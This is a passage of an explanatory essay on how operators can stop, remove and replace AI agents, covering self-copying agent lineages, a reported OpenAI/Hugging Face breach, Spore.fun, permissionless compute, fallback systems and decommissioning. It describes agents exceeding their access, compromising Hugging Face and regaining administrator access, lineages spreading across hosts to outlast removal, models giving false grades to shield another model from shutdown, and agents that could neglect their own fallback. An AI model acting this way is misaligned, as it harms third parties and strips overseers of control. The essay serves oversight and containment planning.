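The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one applies when copying is faster than removal. A lineage that starts with one copy therefore dies out with probability 2/3. If there are ten copies at the start, all ten lineages have to die out, which happens with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

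If removal is at least as fast as copying, the lineage always dies out, but this can take a while. When both rates are three a week, a lineage of ten copies has about a 28% chance of lasting ten weeks. If people raise the removal rate to four a week, that chance falls to about one in 9,000.

The same model shows how much a delay in removing copies matters. Suppose the lineage begins with one copy, no copy stops until people begin removing them, and the rates of three and two apply from then on.

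| Delay before removal begins | Average number of copies by then | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67% |
| 1 day | 1.5 | 57% |
| 3 days | 3.6 | 36% |
| 1 week | 20 | 9% |
| 2 weeks | about 400 | 0.5% |

After two weeks, the effort that would probably have worked on the first day almost certainly fails. People then have to find copies faster or make copying harder, for example by having hosts verify their customers' identities. If such checks cut copying from three a week to less than two, the lineage dies out even if nobody finds copies any faster.

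The model leaves out several things that would help people stop the copies. Copying requires money. The agents that Qu and colleagues describe copy themselves only after saving more than a set "replication budget". If that budget is $100, starting three copies a week requires a surplus of about $43 a day, and copies that compete for the same jobs will each earn less. The number of available hosts is also limited. Copies also tend to share weaknesses. If hundreds of them use the same key to reach an AI model, its supplier can stop them all with one decision.

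Other omissions make the model too optimistic about shutdown. A team that can stop 20 copies a week has capacity for two stops per copy each week when there are ten copies, but only 0.2 when there are 100, so a lineage that outgrows the team becomes steadily harder to shut down. A stopped copy can also restart if its files remain on a disk, so a count of zero running copies may not be final.

### The Hugging Face incident

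The best-documented case of an incomplete shutdown is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
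|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
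| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family still running and shut it down |

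The alert that finally led to a shutdown came 11 days after the agents got back online. Staff reported four days later that everything had stopped, then took six more days to find a version they had missed. OpenAI describes that version as "low-traffic", so it may have had too little activity to attract attention. Nothing in the report suggests that it resisted. OpenAI controlled nearly all the layers of support that an operator can withdraw from its own machines, but it still took ten days from the alert to find the last known copy.

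The agents didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI kept launching new ones. METR found that many more joined the message board when OpenAI started further sets on 10 and 11 July. These newcomers could read what earlier agents had discovered and continue their work. Activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, a week before the decisive alert. METR does not know why so many ended then. Nobody at OpenAI had yet ordered a shutdown, so the group probably shrank because those runs ended, though Hugging Face was also defending itself.

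Things the agents had made also remained after they were stopped, and an operator that counted only running agents would have missed them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier activity in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders ended six programs that the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

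For several days, nobody who knew about the attack on Hugging Face could turn off the machines behind it. OpenAI did not identify itself as the source until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the source had been another company that kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know whom to ask to shut the machines down.

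Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have led it to respond earlier. Its leaders did not know about the message board when they handled the outage on 5 July, although one of its teams had seen agents using such a board in May.

OpenAI has since made or begun several changes:

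- It moved the main model family's weights into restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.
- It is building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of agent, task or workload.
- It plans to specify who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return.

The search tool addresses the failure of 29 July most directly, because staff could use it to search for every copy of a given kind without already having a list. OpenAI was still developing it when the report came out in August. The account of the containment also comes from OpenAI. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour but not the company's response or repairs.

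The incident provides little evidence about agents that try to outlast their operator. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute, steps an agent would take to survive a shutdown. They were trying to pass a test. But a company that can overlook a copy that isn't hiding would probably be even more likely to miss one that is.

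### Spore.fun

At least one public experiment, Spore.fun, has tested agents that do spread. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a supplier of sealed processors, launched it in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing its lineage's transactions and interviewing the developers.

Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself, and its remaining money went into a common fund. The births show the copying condition at work:

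| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A lineage grows while its members leave more than one offspring each, and this one fell below that level in its third generation. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running and had $114,072 in its wallet. If it could spend all of that, it could pay for a $30-a-day server for about ten years.

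Market conditions and the self-destruct rule ended these agents without anyone ordering them to stop. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up the first supply within moments, leaving little for the ordinary buyers a new agent depended on. The developers apparently rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect new agents, so the lineage was less independent than the project's rules suggest. An agent that earned money from useful work might last longer than one that depends on a craze for tokens, and one without a self-destruct rule might sit idle instead of disappearing.

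Spore.fun therefore provides some evidence that such lineages are fragile, but none about how well people can remove them. Thirteen of the 14 agents failed, but the survivor matters more for judging removal because it had enough money to start again. An average across the agents can mislead by hiding this.

### Agents without living owners

Someone also has to give the shutdown order. Two works of speculative design, which explores a possible future by creating documents or products that might exist in it, imagine agents whose owners have died. Neither work is evidence that such agents exist.

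*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is written as a technical standard dated 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. It addresses a real problem. A blockchain does not record that an owner has died, so a dead owner's agent would go on trading, and the family would have nobody to serve with a death certificate or court order.

The paper then describes how its own solution could fail. If ownership passes on proof of death, a thief can forge the proof, and whoever stands to inherit a valuable agent has a motive to murder its owner. Adding checks makes a verified human identity more valuable, which increases the incentive to fake one. In the last stage, the agent hires people to fabricate a human owner and in effect inherits itself.

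*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes agents that start work only after their owner dies. They carry out a will, spend no more than the income from an endowment, and accept donations from anyone. No relative or court could overrule them, and only a mechanism that the owner had agreed to in advance could end them. People can draft such a will on a public website, which only simulates the results. An automated interviewer asks how long the agent should run and what may terminate it, and one participant wanted an agent to keep retouching their photographs forever.

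The interviewer's two questions would also be useful for ordinary agents. Anyone who starts an agent with its own wallet could give it a fixed term and name a second person with the power to stop it, because it may be too late to do either after the owner dies.

### Three places to run

Whether a shutdown order stops every copy depends mainly on where the copies run. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the underlying technology resists intervention. Permissionless compute is near the hard end of this range. Anyone can buy it with cryptocurrency, without an account or proof of identity, from a network of machines owned by many different people. Some of these machines also have sealed hardware.

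| Setting | Who can still act | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One company's data centre | The company, through its machines, network, accounts and stored weights | Whether its list of copies is complete, and whether anything has left the building |
| Rented cloud | Each host for its own machines, the model's supplier, and the operator where it holds the account | Which hosts have copies, and which customers are agents |
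| Permissionless compute with sealed hardware | Each machine's owner, the model's supplier if there is one, and the businesses that handle the agent's money | Where the copies are, what they are doing, and who might pay to revive them |

In a data centre, one organisation can search every machine, so the difficulty is mostly in keeping accurate records. In the Hugging Face incident, the work still took ten days.

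Each cloud host sees only its own customers. If a lineage has copies at 12 hosts and 11 of them shut theirs down, the last copy can rent new machines from those 11 under new names. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that would spread this way. After a person launches the first node, it would rent servers with Bitcoin and start new nodes on them. The developers tested the software on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so how real hosts would respond is unknown.

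Permissionless compute makes it harder to stop every copy, because an agent needs only one host to accept it. If a network has 1,000 hosts that decide independently, and each is 99% likely to refuse an agent, the chance that at least one accepts it is above 99.99%. A law that binds all the hosts would help, because their refusals would no longer be independent, but hosts in some countries might ignore it. A host that wants to comply but can't see inside the sealed programs on its machine may have to stop all of them to be sure of stopping one.

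Hu and Rong emphasise that the deployer can't end such an agent alone unless somebody wrote that power into the program beforehand. Outsiders can verify exactly which program sealed hardware is running, so hosts could agree to run only agents whose code includes a working stop order. A host that cared only about the fee would still accept other agents, but it couldn't claim that it had no way to check.

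### Hosts, model suppliers and exchanges

Sceptics reply that nobody has yet shown an agent surviving a determined attempt to remove it, and that even in the hardest setting an agent depends on businesses that can be regulated. Every copy runs on a machine that somebody owns. An agent that uses a commercial model needs the supplier's permission for each step. An agent that wants ordinary money must use an exchange, and companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which assumes that agents can't be stopped, also predicts that control will shift to services like these, which would refuse to deal with such agents instead of destroying them.

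The available evidence mostly supports the sceptics. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a deployment of language-model agents in the open world, where channels for making money were blocked and the agents' mass posting was mostly ignored. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry in which agents can list their identities. Most identities never became active agents, and on the Ethereum blockchain 53% lacked the expected link to the agent's details. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports that an agent on a public blockchain ran continuously for 2.36 days, with two resumptions from the host's side. In Perez's count of incidents, only six of the agentic systems that no available technology could have stopped were software agents.

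But each of these points of control has a gap. The agents in *OpenLife* responded to obstacles by changing strategy and moving to other platforms. According to Hu and Long, some services already sell access to open models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can avoid suppliers that check their customers. The agent may have to use a weaker model, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon be comparable in ability to the models in the July attack. Freezing an agent's money may only pause it until somebody sends more.

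The sceptics seem right about today's agents, most of which can barely pay for one server. For agents that can pay for several, a lot depends on how quickly hosts remove the copies. If each copy starts three others a week, and hosts take a week on average to find a copy and close its account, the lineage will keep growing. If hosts took two days, each copy would start fewer than one other on average before it was removed, and the lineage would die out. But a host may well take longer than two days to answer a complaint from a company it has never heard of about a customer it can't identify.

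## Replacing a system that others depend on

A host that finds every copy of an agent may still hesitate to stop them if the agent schedules a hospital's operating theatres, and an off switch gives little protection if people are afraid to use it. People who disagree about removal therefore also disagree about whether an operator can safely replace a system once others rely on it, and how much of the work has to happen beforehand.

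### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

Suppose an agent sets off one alarm, which in the earlier false-alarm example meant a 4.5% chance that it was dangerous. If a dangerous agent would do $20 million of damage, stopping this agent prevents 0.045 × $20 million = $900,000 of damage on average. Stopping it is worthwhile only if the disruption costs less than that.

When a company first installs the agent, stopping it suddenly might cost $100,000, because staff still remember how to do the work. If this cost doubles every six months as more teams rely on the agent and experienced staff leave, it passes $900,000 after about 19 months. From then on, the same alarm no longer justifies stopping the agent, even though the agent is no safer and the off switch works just as well.

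The company will probably wait even longer than this calculation suggests, because it pays for the whole disruption if it stops the agent, but if the agent attacks another firm, that firm suffers most of the damage.

### Safe fallback

A proposal known as safe fallback would keep a weaker but more trusted system ready to take over when the main one has to stop. The fallback could be an older model, a simple program or human staff. Developers would build and test it in advance, and regulators would require them to do so, much as they require hospitals to have backup generators.

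For example, a company might use a powerful model to watch its network for intruders. The model's supplier receives credible reports that instances of the model are planning an attack together. The supplier redirects the company's requests to an older model, with instructions adjusted for that model, and the company puts its own security experts on call. The main model returns only after investigators have found and fixed the problem.

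How quickly the fallback has to start depends on the work:

| Work | Tolerable gap | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a patient's medication | Seconds | A fixed dose within safe limits, and a nurse |
| Checking card payments for fraud | Minutes | An older model, with lower spending limits |
| Managing a company's servers | Hours | Fixed rules, and staff who approve purchases |
| Tutoring students | Days | None |

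In the top two rows, somebody has to pay for machines that stand idle until an emergency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations regularly review their plans for backup systems and the thresholds for deactivating an AI system. That seems wise, because a fallback that worked two years ago may not be able to handle today's volume.

An older model kept as a fallback may also share the main model's flaws, so a trick that hijacks one might hijack both. The gap in ability between the two tends to widen, and switching to a trusted model that is five years old could be almost as disruptive as having no fallback. In that case, narrow programs for particular jobs may be better fallbacks than old general-purpose models.

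The main system should not maintain its own fallback. An agent that administers a company's servers could let its fallback become outdated, through neglect or on purpose, and so make itself harder to remove without disobeying any order.

A fallback also can't stop an agent that rents its own servers. It might still help indirectly, because authorities could shut down a whole data centre with less harm to its other users.

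### Living wills for banks

Banks offer the closest precedent for this kind of preparation. After the 2008 financial crisis, laws in the United States and Europe required plans for winding down large banks without a panic or a public bailout. These resolution plans, often called living wills, identify the services that have to continue, the staff and contracts they depend on, and who could take over. In the United States, a large bank writes its own plan and regulators review it.

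A similar plan for an AI system would list its essential tasks, its accounts and its fallback. Writing it would also make the operator think about removal while there is still time to simplify the system. If the plan shows that nobody could run payroll without the system, the operator can fix this before an emergency.

The comparison fails in an important way because a bank's ordinary operations are usually sound even when it runs out of money. The authorities can put new owners in charge and keep the same employees and computers working, so customers may notice little. When an operator removes an AI system because it is dangerous, the system that does the work is the problem, so somebody else has to take over the work immediately. An AI system may also be able to start a second copy of itself over a weekend, which a bank can't do, and it may have made commitments that nobody wrote down,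 whereas a bank's debts are mostly on record.

Even a finished plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse when the bank got into trouble in March 2023. They arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead, because they feared that carrying out the plan would spread the panic. An operator is more likely to use a plan that it has already rehearsed.

### A replacement, step by step

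A software company might have an agent that manages a cloud budget of $400,000 a month. The agent rents and releases about 300 servers at three hosts, signs one-year contracts when they come with a discount, and pays from an account the company tops up. It runs on two of the servers it rents. The company wants to install a newer agent and has no particular reason to distrust the old one.

Published requirements cover much of what the company has to do. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has three statements on decommissioning: agencies must plan it (statement 40), shut the system down (41) and complete the documentation (42). NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deals with phasing systems out in a section called GOVERN 1.7, and with deactivating systems that don't work as intended in MANAGE 2.4. For the cloud-budget agent, the procedure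 might go like this:

1. The company makes an inventory of what the agent runs, owes and can access, and of everyone who relies on it. It uses the hosts' bills and login records, not the agent's own list. It discovers 12 unrecorded servers and a weekly forecast that the finance department depends on. Statement 40 requires an impact analysis that identifies such dependencies, and for GOVERN 1.7 NIST suggests looking in both directions, at what the system needs and at what needs the system.
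2. It rehearses the fallback. For two days, one of them busy, a simple program adds and removes servers by fixed rules while an employee approves purchases. The program doesn't hunt for discounts, so it wastes about 15% of the budget, or $2,000 a day.
3. It freezes new commitments. The agent can keep existing servers running but can't sign contracts or open accounts. Otherwise, a one-year contract from the agent's last afternoon would bind its successor.
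4. It transfers control. The successor gets new keys, not copies of the old ones, and the money moves to an account that the old agent can't use. The old agent can still read the usage figures.
5. It runs both agents in parallel for a month. Only the successor can spend, so the two can't both rent servers for the same job. The old agent makes recommendations, and staff investigate when the two disagree. If the successor fails, the fallback takes over.
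6. It cuts off the old agent with a signed order, stops all its instances and deletes its identity from every connected service.
7. Someone who didn't carry out the cut-off checks for remaining activity. This person watches for attempts to use the old keys and reads each host's next bill.
8. The company preserves the records. Statement 41 requires agencies to keep compliance records, including those from the retirement itself, and NIST suggests preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review.
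9. It releases the hardware. Under statement 41, this means wiping servers and storage, and ending cloud instances so that no data remains. A final report then records what happened and what the company learned.

A month of parallel running has only a one-in-three chance of including a job that the agent runs quarterly, so staff have to find such jobs during the inventory. If the agent pays from a wallet that only it can open, staff should confirm that the money has arrived before starting the fifth step.

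Step 6 deletes the agent's identity rather than only revoking its passwords. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, argues that revoking credentials is not enough because someone could issue new ones as long as the identity exists. It recommends a deletion signal that spreads automatically to every connected system, but the standard that would extend such signals to agents is still a draft, and existing methods work best inside a single organisation. The company would probably have to ask each of its three hosts to delete the agent's account, and check that they had done so.

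The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, an addendum for AI agents, calls for operators to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. Before doing this, an agency should copy the logs and memory to an archive so that it doesn't destroy the records it should keep under statement 41. NIST's examples of material to preserve include usernames and passwords. These may help investigators reconstruct what the agent could reach, but the company should make sure they no longer work.

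None of these provisions covers an agent that might work against its own replacement. Statement 40 requires agencies to tell employees, partners and users when and why a system will retire, so the agent may find out too. As with an expiring term, a company that worries about resistance can restrict the agent before announcing the retirement. Private companies can also easily ignore the provisions, because the Australian standard is for government agencies and NIST calls its suggestions voluntary.

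In an emergency, the company cuts off the agent at once, switches to the fallback, and only then makes its inventory. Running on the fallback wastes $2,000 a day, so the company could do this for 450 days before the waste reached the $900,000 of expected damage in the earlier example. A single weak alarm would therefore be enough reason to stop the agent, provided the fallback works.

### Whether to trust the successor

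A smooth handover achieves little if the new agent has the old one's faults. The old agent can pass on its faults, even unintentionally, if it helps to build, test or choose its successor. Suppose the company scores each candidate by how closely it matches the old agent's past decisions. If the old agent has wrongly kept 40 idle servers running for a year, a candidate that also keeps them running will score higher than one that turns them off.

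Deliberate influence would be harder to find. In the experiments described earlier, some models gave false grades to protect another model from shutdown, and a model might do the same for a successor that shares its goals. Ye and colleagues found that even experts are poor at predicting the side effects of ordinary-looking data, so reading the successor's training data might not expose the problem.

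AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on the judgement of the systems being measured. It also doesn't measure how much Claude influenced its successors, since one decision about which safety tests to run could matter more than months of routine programming. But the rise is so steep that developers soon won't be able to assume that people designed each new model from scratch.

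An operator can reduce the risk by using separate evaluators. NIST suggests that organisations separate the management of AI development from testing, partly because independent testers may be less prone to groupthink and less reluctant to abandon a project that has already taken a lot of effort. The outgoing system should therefore not write its successor's tests, see the answers or grade the results. If a fault appears in one task out of 200, testing about 600 randomly chosen tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the outgoing system chooses the tasks, it could leave out every one that reveals the fault, however many are run.

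The operator could also choose a successor that a different developer trained, since the outgoing system will have had little chance to influence it. This is fairly easy for the software company, which can buy from another supplier and rewrite its instructions and tools, but hardly an option for a developer that sells its own models. Models from different developers may also share faults because they learned from much of the same text.

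Finally, the operator could return to an older version. The outgoing system can't have influenced a model finished before it existed, and the older model's weaknesses are better known. But some of those weaknesses may be security holes that attackers have since learned to exploit. If each generation helped to build the next, the operator may also have to go back several generations to find one it trusts, and that model will become less able to do the work each year. An old model is therefore more useful as a fallback, or as one of the evaluators, than as a permanent successor.

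The company can still ask the outgoing agent for handover notes. The 40 idle servers might be a reserve for one customer's annual sale, for example, and the agent may have the only record of this. The company can check the notes with the customer, but it should not let the agent choose its own replacement.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can resist a retirement too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI then tried twice to remove it.

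| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| Within days | After protests, OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT, with a temporary exception for organisations |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception ends |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work and other practical tasks, and 27% described a relationship with it, for example as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. They do show a limit of fallback systems, which can take over a person's tasks but can't replace a relationship with the old model. Lai also found that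 users who described the change as forced on them were more likely to frame their protest in terms of rights, although this doesn't prove that the lack of choice caused the protest.

Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one effectively for its users. The campaign to save the model cited an analysis of the same number of posts in May 2026, three months before Wu's paper, so the campaign and the paper may be connected. The conclusion is still plausible, and it would apply equally to a company whose procedures have developed around one agent's habits.

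OpenAI handled the second removal differently. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since made the personalities of newer models more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Gizmochina (2026) reported that by 18 February more than 22,000 people had signed a petition to save the model, and a few had cancelled their subscriptions. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises and giving too little notice.

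This time OpenAI did not give in. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed the model from all ChatGPT plans after 3 April and moved users' existing conversations to newer models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, although Wu notes that on 17 February the company withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to bring the model back for paying users.

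The second attempt may have succeeded because users had two weeks' notice and had been able to use the old and new models side by side for six months. The notice and the overlap closely resemble the announcement and parallel running in the cloud-budget example. But two attempts are too few to show why the second succeeded, and OpenAI may have been more determined that time.

The first attempt to remove GPT-4o is more worrying for safety. OpenAI reversed the removal within about a day because paying customers demanded it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The same customers would probably have been just as upset if OpenAI had removed the model because it was dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.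 The study also treats the protest as more a grief reaction than a considered judgement about lost abilities. That seems too sweeping, given how many users described real damage to their work.

People defended GPT-4o even though nothing suggests that it tried to win their support. The same could happen with the cloud-budget agent. Engineers may like it because it never refuses them a server, and if the fallback does refuse, they will ask for the old agent back on the first morning. It would be better for the company to find this out during the rehearsal, when bringing the agent back is still harmless.
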